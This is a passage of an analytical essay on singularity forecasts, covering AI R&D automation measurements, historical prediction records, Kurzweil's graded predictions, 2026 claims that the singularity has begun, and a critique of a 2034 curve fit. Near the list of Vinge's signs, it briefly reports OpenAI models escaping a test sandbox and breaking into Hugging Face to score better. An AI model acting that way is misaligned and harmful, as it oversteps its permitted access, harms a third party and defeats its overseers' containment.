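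凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Anthropic then used Claude to investigate how people and AI carried out each kind of task and a separate Claude model to grade the results, so the records, the method and the grader all came from the company. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers the company's accompanying proposals for outside scrutiny.

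Anthropic has nevertheless reported no sustained twofold speed-up in its overall progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this limit at the company, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code.

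Other measurements from 2026 also depend heavily on who made them and what they counted:

| Measurement | Result | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter | Anthropic |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | about fourfold | Anthropic |
| Technical workers' estimates of their gain | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from a survey |
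| Share of research computing used to run coding models | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Daily AI spending by the median researcher | from near zero in February to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

The last figure comes from a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to a new model. Both OpenAI figures measure how much AI its researchers use. That use may be a sign that they find AI valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster they make discoveries, and lines of code have a similar weakness.

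METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has tried to measure the discoveries themselves. It used a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and where 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, although METR calls this very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, but they made only small contributions.

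This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares AI agents to robots picking fruit. The robots quickly clear the low branches, so their early successes are little evidence of how they will do higher up. The test is hard because it starts from a program that experts had already improved dozens of times, but a self-improvement loop would have to keep passing tests of that kind.

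### A threshold and a rough estimate

Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, tried to calculate whether the loop is strong enough. They asked when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or training hardware. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of AI ability) × (AI ability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

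Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. It has been tripling every year, and research effort has grown at roughly the same rate, so the return to research is about 1. AI ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, where a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, which means that doubling the efficiency of AI has to double the research effort that goes into improving it.

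Nobody has measured the middle quantity properly. For a rough estimate, the economists took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated and spread it over the 16 points of progress since February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on productivity. This gives 9% a point; 15% a point would have required a gain of about ninefold. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

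The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the economists say, and that makes their conclusion safer. Their value for the return to research is less certain. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, by 董, reports that the paper by Hinton and his co-authors cites estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, drawn from the history of three areas of AI research. Those values lower the threshold in the condition to between 13% and 8%, and if it is 8%, even 9% would be enough. But if companies now use far more AI in their research than in 2024, research effort has been growing faster than the economists assumed, and the true return may be below 1.

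Hinton's group also gives something close to a date, counted from the full automation of AI research, which hasn't happened. If it did happen and similar returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's advances would take five weeks. In an unbroken loop, the pace has risen tenfold when nine-tenths of the time to the pole has passed, so the pole would come about 20 months after full automation. The group, which includes senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed in a personal capacity. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

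One of them, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, had estimated in May a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided. Even if he is right, Good's third step would still be unsettled, because a machine can build its successor without building it any faster than people did.

Two members of Cunningham's group, writing for METR (2026) in July, called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A better estimate would require figures that the companies have but mostly don't publish, especially how much they spend on running AI for their own research and how much more research each new model makes possible than the last.

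## How the predictions have turned out

By December 2026, five of the twelve dates in this table had failed and one had roughly come true. Five others are still open, with deadlines between 2029 and 2045.

| Author | Made | Event predicted | Date | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | Human thought reaches the limit of its possibilities | 1921 | failed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | failed |
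| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | failed |
| Moravec | 1978 | Machines equivalent to humans | "perhaps" the 1980s | failed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | A general theory of problem solving | 1987–2010 | too vague to judge |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | A machine with many times the capacity of all computer scientists | about 2016–2044 | open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
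| Moravec | 1998 | $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain (10^14) | 2020s | roughly met |
| Moravec | 1998 | Machines match all human abilities | about 2040 | open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain (2 × 10^16) | 2023 | failed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | open, but loosely defined |

Solomonoff gave intervals instead of years. The table adds up his likelier ones, starting in 1985 and taking "a few years" to mean three.

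Adams's and von Foerster's ideas failed along with their dates. Adams predicted that thought would reach its limit in 1921, but quantum mechanics came four years later, and his law gives a different year if one counts in months. Von Foerster's margin of error runs until May 2032, but his idea that a larger population always grows faster stopped being true in the 1960s. The other three failures did less damage to the ideas behind them. Good's argument about machines designing machines never depended on the year 2000. Moravec raised his early estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold but kept his method. Kurzweil's price forecast was years too early, but computing kept getting cheaper.

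The failed predictions are evidence against the methods that produced the dates, and against anyone who was very confident in them. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a machine is coming, because the predictions would have failed whether the machine is a year away or impossible.

### Ninety-five predictions of AI

Because a few famous forecasters are a poor sample, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger one: 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had collected from literature from the 1950s onwards. Many were scenarios, plans or claims that AI is impossible, but 95 gave a date for a machine that could match human thinking. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these 95 to a single "median" year.

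Some of the predictions take judgement to interpret. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 is clear as stated, but the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and readers have to study the paper carefully to work out what would count as one.

The predicted dates disagreed widely. The most common prediction, made in over a third of cases, was that AI lay 15 to 25 years in the future. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same data, cynically explains the usual stereotype of 20 to 30 years as close enough for people to care and far enough off for the predictor to have retired. A reader commented that a shorter period seemed more likely, since people rarely check predictions and only need time to forget them.

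A more charitable explanation is that nobody can get good at forecasting AI. Forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day. Armstrong and Sotala argued for reasons like this that experts should not be expected to show much skill.

The sample is also biased toward early dates, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. No analysis of the sample can remove this bias. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The database apparently counts the whole survey as one prediction, giving dozens of cautious researchers the same weight as one enthusiast.

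The famous predictions were less typical than one might expect. When they were made, Good's deadline was 35 years away, Kurzweil's two dates were 30 and 40 years away, and Moravec's date for full human abilities was about 42 years away. Kurzweil has also kept to 2029 for 27 years, so that date is now only three years away and his prediction can soon be checked, unlike one that is always "in twenty years".

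### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning roughly that an expert had given no further reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. The column's 62 marked and 33 unmarked predictions matched their counts of experts and non-experts, and both men agreed that they had made this mistake.

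Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as experts on some occasions and non-experts on others. These repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but other people were in the wrong group too.

Armstrong then repeated the comparison with four groups from an edited version of the same data. The "AGI" group consists of researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can.

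| Group | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference does not show which group is more accurate, because AGI researchers may know more, or people who think AGI is close may be more likely to take up the subject. Nobody can tell which group was right until AGI arrives or many more of the predicted dates have passed. The mistake does not affect the comparison with failed predictions, which did not depend on the faulty column.

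### Predictions within the predictor's lifetime

Another suspicion is that people predict what they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She compared the dates they gave with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the dates matched for every colleague. Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, and described the favoured date as the latest at which a prediction can come true within its author's lifetime.

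Armstrong and Sotala tested the strict claim that predictors expect AI to arrive just before they die. They compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no such pattern. Many dates fell well before the expected death, and many fell well after it. According to *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala's work made the test more rigorous than an earlier attempt.

The forecasters in the table don't fit the strict version well either. Adams died three years before 1921, when he would have been 83. Good was 84 at the end of the century and lived a little over eight more years. Von Foerster would have turned 115 on his doomsday date. Vinge would have been 85 or 86 at the end of his predicted window, but he died in 2024. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045.

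A looser version, in which people tend to pick dates they could live to see, is harder to rule out. Someone aged fifty who makes the usual prediction of twenty years will be seventy when it falls due, which fits the pattern Maes found, even if they never thought about death. The database also covers predictions of when AI will arrive, while Maes's colleagues were predicting a technology that might save their own lives. Wishful thinking could easily be stronger in the second case, and the 95 predictions do not test that.

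### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is best known for predictions whose dates have not yet arrived, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also makes many smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019. This makes him one of the few forecasters in this field with a record long enough to assess. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book as one of five case studies, which also include the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting and the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not understanding.

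In 2010, Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. He rated 115 of the 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his grading, 86% were entirely or essentially correct. In another count that year, he had credited himself with 102 of 108 predictions.

Armstrong divided the same material into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, an internet forum whose readers mostly take the prospect of powerful AI seriously. Nine people took part. They worked through the statements in random order, some judging only ten and others all 172, and made 531 judgements between them:

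- true: 146 (27%)
- weakly true: 82 (15%)
- weakly false: 73 (14%)
- false: 172 (32%)
- impossible to decide: 58 (11%)

Of the judgements Armstrong counted, 43% were favourable, which is half of Kurzweil's own figure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kurzweil counted predictions rather than judgements, but this can't explain such a large gap.

Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's accuracy probably comes from how generously markers read his sentences. For example, he predicted that translating telephones would be commonly used in 2009. Speech translation software existed by then, but hardly anyone used it on the telephone. A marker could call the prediction right because the technology had arrived, or wrong because it wasn't commonly used. Many of his predictions are ambiguous in this way. Kurzweil also gave himself credit for predictions he thought were only a year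 or two late. The total also depends on how a marker divides a paragraph into predictions, because a safe remark about smaller computers can count as one success or four.

The volunteers may have judged some predictions too strictly or been unaware that some technologies existed. But unlike Kurzweil, they had no obvious stake in the result. Their score seems to better reflect what an ordinary reader in 1999 would have understood the book to predict. It isn't a bad score for ten-year forecasts about a fast-moving field.

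Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than his ten-year predictions. In 2020 Armstrong organised a second assessment, in which more than thirty volunteers judged 105 statements and marked more than half of them outright false. These predictions looked twenty years ahead, and they relied more heavily on software, virtual reality and computing prices falling faster than they did. Some predictions came true late. Kurzweil expected people to be starting relationships with automated companions and teachers, which sounded fanciful in 2020 but was ordinary by 2025.

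Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test, with two-hour interviews, by that year. If he tends to name the right development but date it several years too early, human-level AI could still arrive in the 2030s, but he would lose the bet. It is one of the few singularity predictions with a proper test of whether it came true.

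### Announcements that it has begun

In 2026 several people who run AI companies stopped giving dates for the singularity and said that it was already under way. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. On 20 May he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", and Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that he called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. Musk, who had made the claim in January, wrote on 22 July, "We are in the Singularity". Altman agreed in a podcast released three days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as calling it "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table".

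Jack Clark of Anthropic made the longest case that the singularity has begun. He gave it as a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October and published the text in his newsletter as "Inside the Event Horizon" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and told the audience of bankers and economists that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". In a later issue, *Import AI 482*, he treated this as settled, referring in passing to "the singularity which has already begun".

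Good's definition is the easiest to apply, because it requires a machine that far surpasses any person at *all* intellectual activities. Musk's own wording in late July, that AI "is already superhuman at many things", falls short of that (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, compared AI's abilities with ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten.

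Marcus counted in July, and as a party to the bet. Clark's evidence is more recent and much more favourable to the machines. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the best score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. Physicists had also just published a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One of them, Suvrat Raju, said he knew of no individual who could solve a significant fraction of these without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties, in per cent. When its answers differed from the official ones, the experts checked their own calculations and in several cases found subtle errors, which brought the score to 49 out of 50. (Checking only the disagreements can hardly lower a score, but the errors were real.)

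By Good's standard, that is one intellectual activity, or a few. Clark's newsletter also reports a test in which people and machines answer questions about things a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People got 93% right and GPT-6 Astra got 54%. On a set of 21 machine-learning tasks with a budget of $200 each, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score by 58.8 points, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher. That result is close, and this kind of work matters most for Good's loop, but it is still some way short of far surpassing "any man however clever".

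No one has seen an intelligence explosion either. Axios noted in August that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman thought the threshold had been crossed. Shivam reports that Russell explained his doubt to *Business Insider* by citing Altman's recent statement that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

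Vinge's definition is slightly easier to meet. It requires greater-than-human intelligence to be driving progress, but people and computers working closely enough together could count. A mathematician with GPT-6 Astra can do things that no mathematician could do alone in 2023. But Vinge thought in 1993 that a scientist with a good workstation could already beat any written intelligence test, so he must have had something stronger in mind. Clark describes machines speeding up science, which is closer to the version Vinge attributed to von Neumann, in which ordinary progress becomes too fast.

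Clark's version has the advantage of being measurable. He cited Anthropic modelling in which American output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly. The economy now produces about $32 trillion a year, so it would have to grow roughly 8% a year. That would be exceptionally fast for a rich country, but slower than China grew for most of three decades.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where nothing special happens to travellers when they cross the horizon. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his view that AI shows only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because it can't keep learning on the job. He said using it is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day".

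Bostrom may be right that nobody would notice the crossing into a singularity, in which case Altman and Musk are guessing that it has happened. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected, like Kelly, that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point, which makes the feeling of being at one very weak evidence that we are.

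Hassabis's "foothills" claim withstands all of these objections, and Marcus himself called it safer. It holds up partly because it commits Hassabis to so little, since it could be true even if the singularity were still a very long way off.

### Vinge's signs of approach

Vinge's 1993 essay contains something more useful than a definition, a list of what people should notice as the singularity gets closer. Several items on it are now visible, in some form:

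- *Machines take over higher and higher levels of work, until there is "true technological unemployment".* The first half is happening, most clearly in programming. The second is not. ABC News describes thousands of job cuts that companies attribute to AI, but Marcus cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of large employers hiring again because of AI's costs and limitations.
- *Ideas spread faster, and the most radical soon become commonplace.* The singularity is a fair example. Altman remembers it as a lunch-table joke, and Clark has now explained it to central bankers.
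- *Other creative people share the science-fiction writers' difficulty.* Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once computers could produce any image. Since anyone can now generate a convincing picture or film clip from a sentence, that worry looks well founded.
- *The event that sets it off surprises even the researchers.* In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which certainly surprised people.

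The last item has caused the most argument. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-in showed incompetence, because sandboxing software is routine and OpenAI had done it badly. Marcus added that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Vinge imagined researchers adjusting a few settings and finding that their program had woken up. A program that breaks into another company to do better on a test is alarming for other reasons, but it is still pursuing the goal people gave it.

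Vinge also expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. Shivam cites a count of the days between Anthropic's main releases, which fell from 444 to 186 and then 73. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, all the later ones combined would have totaled less than two months. But they levelled off at around 60 days each in 2026. Version numbers are also partly a marketing decision, so the gaps are an imperfect measure of technical progress.

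Most of the signs on Vinge's list would also appear with a technology that was merely very useful. Printing, for example, spread radical ideas, and photography left painters wondering what to do next. Mass unemployment among skilled workers would be harder to explain without machines that can do nearly everything, but it has not yet appeared. Hardware progress also did not level off early, as Vinge would have expected if his prediction were failing.

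### What Clark told the policymakers

Unlike the other announcements, Clark's lecture discussed at some length how governments have responded. He said he had told them for ten years that powerful AI would need enormous amounts of computing, and that the best preparation was to build power stations and data centres, but "not many policymakers listened." Data centres are now concentrated in the United States, China and increasingly the Middle East, and prices are rising.

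He expects the same problem to recur with laboratories. If AI proposes far more drugs than clinical trials can test, patients won't benefit from the extra ones, so regulators would need faster ways to move discoveries into use. He also wants regulators to slow some things down, and has called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI companies, strict human oversight of biological research, and probably rules for AI systems that do AI research.

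This is Clark's recollection alone, and his company profits when governments build data centres. He also describes a failure to invest early, which does not show that governments had lost the ability to decide. Those that ignored his advice may have doubted the forecast or had better uses for the money. Clark plainly believes governments can still decide, since his call for restraint would otherwise be pointless. But he thinks time is short. He said Carl Sagan had imagined humanity growing wiser over hundreds of thousands of years, and "we instead have a handful of years".

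Axios quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior technologist at Google, as writing that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".

### What forecasters expect now

Few professional forecasters give a date for the singularity. They date particular abilities, and which ability they choose makes a large difference.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, asks when AI could do all the programming at a leading AI company. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about general AI, each listing tests that a single system must pass. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much harder standard, requiring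 AI to outdo nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces all the programmers at a leading AI company | around the end of this decade |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and explores an old video game | August 2028 |
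| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI outdoes 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates are the forecasts as of July 2026, and each combines the views of about 1,800 or 1,900 people. Both questions are about "general AI", but the dates are four years apart, probably partly because one question requires a robot dexterous enough to build a model car.

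The last two dates, 2047 and 2050, are the Institute's panel's middle estimates on the assumption that such AI will exist before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80%. Because this leaves a 20% chance that it won't, the date by which the panel thinks such AI is more likely than not to exist must be later than 2050.

Marcus's "not this decade" is compatible with every row of the table except possibly the first two, and he was talking about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than anything in the table. Kurzweil's 2029 falls between Metaculus's two dates and about twenty years before the Institute's. A 2025 analysis of more than 8,000 predictions, cited by Live Science, found that some experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within a few decades, which fits almost any of these forecasts.

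The Institute's dates are 21 and 24 years away, within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found the largest cluster of predictions. That could be a coincidence, because the panel was answering a survey question, not volunteering a date. The Institute surveys the panel repeatedly, so it should become clear over the next few years whether the forecast stays at 2050 or moves later as time passes.

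## The forecast that collective decisions about AI break down in 2034

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen predicts that on 18 July 2034 people will lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines. Clark thinks governments have only a few years to adapt to AI, but he doesn't give a date.

The essay is partly a joke. It has a countdown timer and gives the date to the millisecond, and Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged" in the introduction. But he used real data, corrected it when a reader found mistakes, and seems to mean what he says about institutions. Hacker News Recap's *February 10th, 2026* (2026), a podcast episode about that day's most popular posts on a forum for programmers, put the essay first.

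### Five series and one peak

Pedersen collected five measures of AI progress and looked for a pole in each.

| Series | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU scores | Marks on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | no peak |
| Tokens per dollar (logarithm) | How much text a model processes for a given price | no peak |
| Intervals between releases (inverted) | How quickly major new models follow one another | no peak |
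| "Emergent" papers | AI papers about emergence posted on the website arXiv in the past 12 months | peak at 18 July 2034 |
| Copilot's share of code | How much code programmers leave to an AI assistant | only two readings |

To each series he fitted

y = k / (t_s − t) + c

This is the simple hyperbola with a constant, c, added so that the curve can start at any height. For each possible pole t_s, he found the k and c that fitted best and calculated R², the share of the variation the curve accounts for.

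His first attempt looked for the single pole that best suited all five series together, and it always put the pole at the latest date he allowed. A hyperbola becomes straighter as its pole moves further away, so if the data lie on a straight line, every postponement of the pole improves the fit. If a series rises by m a year and the pole lies T years after its midpoint, then s years from the midpoint the hyperbola differs from a line by about m·s²/T. For five years of data, the difference at each end is about an eighth of the total rise when the pole is ten years away, and about an 800th when it is a thousand years away.

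Pedersen therefore counted a series only if its R² peaked at a finite date and fell for later dates. Only the paper count passed. Without it, the date returns to the limit of the range he searched.

Copilot's share could never have passed the test, because two readings can't determine a date when k and c are both free. With invented readings of 20% in 2022 and 40% in 2025, a pole in 2030 fits exactly if k ≈ 267 and c ≈ −13, and so does a pole in 2100 if k = 39,000 and c = −480.

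The rule also explains why the date stayed the same to the millisecond when Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores and ran the fit again. A reader, Connor Shepherd, had pointed out the errors, which were 88.7% instead of 88.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 90.8% instead of 91.8% for o1, and 89.6% instead of 90.8% for GPT-4.5. As Pedersen himself says, MMLU had no influence on the date, so the unchanged date is no evidence that the forecast is robust.

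### Exponential growth would pass too

The peak rule tests whether a series curves upwards, not whether it is hyperbolic, because Pedersen compared hyperbolas only with one another and with a straight line. Exponential growth also curves upwards, so some hyperbola with a finite pole will always fit it better than a line.

The table applies his rule to a quantity that has no pole. The quantity starts at 1, doubles every two years and is measured once a year.

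| Years measured | Best-fitting pole | R² of that hyperbola | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | year 8.2 | 99.99% | 96% |
| 0 to 6 | year 9.7 | 99.95% | 92% |
| 0 to 8 | year 11.3 | 99.87% | 88% |

The fits are very close, but the dates they predict are all spurious. The predicted date also moves about a year and a half later for every two years of new data. This gives a simple way to check Pedersen's forecast. If the paper count is growing exponentially, anyone who repeats his fit in a few years should get a date well after 2034.

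In 2025 a forum user made the same comparison using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. He reported that a hyperbola with a pole in the near future fitted them better than an exponential, but he had fitted one curve to the raw values and the other to their logarithms. When another user fitted both curves the same way, the exponential was the better fit, and the first user accepted the correction.

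Pedersen's choice of formula also affects the date. If he had squared the denominator, the best-fitting pole would be about one and a half times as far from the middle of the data. For a series centred on 2023, that would move the date from 2034 to about 2040. He gives a 95% confidence interval, which he finds by moving the pole in both directions until the fit becomes clearly worse, but this interval assumes the formula is right. Even with the right formula, it is probably too narrow if his readings are less than a year apart, because overlapping twelve-month totals count many of the same papers.

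A longer series wouldn't guarantee a better date, as von Foerster's doomsday showed, and new data won't quickly show whether the growth is hyperbolic or exponential. On Pedersen's hyperbola, the amount by which the yearly total of papers grows each year should quadruple between February 2026 and April 2030, when the time to the pole has halved. On an exponential that doubles every two years, it would grow by a factor of 4.3. By June 2032 it would have grown sixteenfold on the hyperbola and ninefold on the exponential, a difference that should be easier to detect.

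### Are the machines really improving steadily?

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are "freaking out about it at an accelerating rate". The claim about machines depends heavily on how he prepared the data. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line means that the number of tokens a dollar buys is growing exponentially. MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so they could never approach a pole however fast the models improved. Pedersen acknowledges that MMLU scores are reaching their ceiling, but his rule can't distinguish a series that levels off from one that rises steadily, since neither produces a peak.

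The release intervals may have a similar problem. Korotayev's turning points, for example, come at intervals proportional to the time left before his pole. If Pedersen "inverted" the release intervals by turning the scale upside down, a series like that would look like a straight line, and he would have had to plot releases per year to see the acceleration.

He also justified the hyperbola by arguing that better AI speeds up AI research. That feedback should produce a pole in the machines' abilities, but he found none there. It is no reason to expect a pole in the number of papers about emergence. Papers do prompt other papers, but he would need a separate argument that they do so faster and faster without limit.

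### What the paper count measures

Pedersen treats papers about emergence as a measure of how much attention people are paying to AI's surprises. To support that, he would need to adjust for the growth of AI research as a whole, which has been very fast in recent years, but he doesn't. If the whole field doubles in size, the number of papers about emergence can double without anyone becoming more interested in it.

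Scientific output has been growing for a long time. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher Chollet notes that the number of scientists doubled roughly every fifteen years in the twentieth century, and that the number of papers also grew exponentially. Chollet expects papers to increase along with scientists because the average scientist's output is unlikely to change much. An increase in papers would be a poor sign of mass agitation if it came from more researchers writing at the usual rate.

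The statistician Donoho (2023) has another explanation for the pace. He thinks the steady flow of results in machine learning comes from research practices that let people reproduce one another's work with almost no effort, and that outsiders mistake this flow for some new superpower. If so, papers may be multiplying partly because they are easier to produce. Pedersen, by contrast, writes that less than a third of AI research is reproducible and that under 5% of researchers share their code. Both accounts can't be true of the same research, though Donoho may be describing the most open part of the field.

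A count of papers about emergence can also rise because the word becomes fashionable. In 2022 researchers, many of them at Google, popularised "emergent abilities" as a name for skills that appear only in larger models. The next year a Stanford group argued that many of these were an illusion created by how tests are scored. In 2025 other researchers coined "emergent misalignment" for models that start behaving badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Papers that announce a surprise, dispute one or adopt the new term would all add to the count.

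Another measure of attention has fallen instead. Castillo, in *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up*, found that arXiv papers made up a rapidly falling share of the stories on that forum. An earlier peak came around 2019, when 41% of the hundred most popular papers were about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The decline doesn't show that programmers are losing interest in AI, since they may have moved from reading papers to discussing products. But it is a reminder that enthusiasm for a topic usually rises and falls.

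Pedersen acknowledges much of this. He says the date is really when "AI emergence research goes vertical", that the curve may flatten as the hype wears off, and that everything depends on whether excitement in the field leads or follows events.

### From attention to decisions

Pedersen connects the curve to institutions by assuming that the pole marks the moment when AI's surprises arrive faster than people can process them, and that people who can't keep up can't decide coherently either. The fit tests neither assumption. One reader's notes on Pedersen's essay conflate the paper count with institutions' behavior, describing the count as "human institutional response".

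Even if the curve is right, the first step doesn't imply a breakdown in 2034. People's capacity to process surprises must be finite, so the curve would exceed it before the pole. If surprises followed the simple hyperbola, people who could handle twice as many a year as they faced in February 2026 would reach their limit in April 2030, and people who could handle four times as many would reach it in June 2032. The date depends on their capacity, which Pedersen doesn't measure and which new tools or larger staffs could increase.

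It is also doubtful that more papers about surprising behaviour make institutions less able to act. An institution's response time begins with noticing a change, which is what researchers who study unexpected behaviour in AI are doing. A regulator with a thousand such papers may be better prepared than one with ten, or worse prepared if the papers contradict each other or make the important findings hard to find, but the number of papers doesn't show which.

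Pedersen supports the rest with examples from 2025 and early 2026. Only some of them concern collective decisions:

- The European Union had delayed its rules for high-risk AI to 2027, and the United States had revoked its 2023 executive order on AI and then issued one meant to override state laws. These are the most relevant cases. But a postponement can be a considered decision, and a new president who cancels his predecessor's order may know exactly what he wants.
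- Employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025, and more than 55,000 of these explicitly cited AI. That is about 5%.
- Pedersen says that trust collapses when governments visibly can't keep up, and adds that global trust in AI has fallen to 56%. That figure is about AI, not governments, and it is still a majority.
- The ten largest companies made up 40.7% of the S&P 500 share index, a higher share than at the peak of the dot-com boom. Investors may be making a mistake, but they are not making a decision together.
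- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a halt to building data centres, and Donald Trump's supporters were split over whether AI helps business or hurts workers. Arguments like these are how democracies normally begin to deal with a new problem.

His best idea comes from the layoffs. He cites a *Harvard Business Review* article saying that companies were cutting jobs because of what AI might do, not what it had done. If people act on forecasts, a widespread belief in a coming singularity could disrupt institutions even if the belief is false, whatever level machines have reached. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't depend on a pole, since it would work just as well with a straight line that people believed was about to curve upwards.

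Pedersen also calls these disruptions "descriptions of 2026, not predictions for 2034". This makes his claim hard to refute, because trouble before 2034 counts as an early effect and he has already allowed for the curve bending before then.

### A version that could fail

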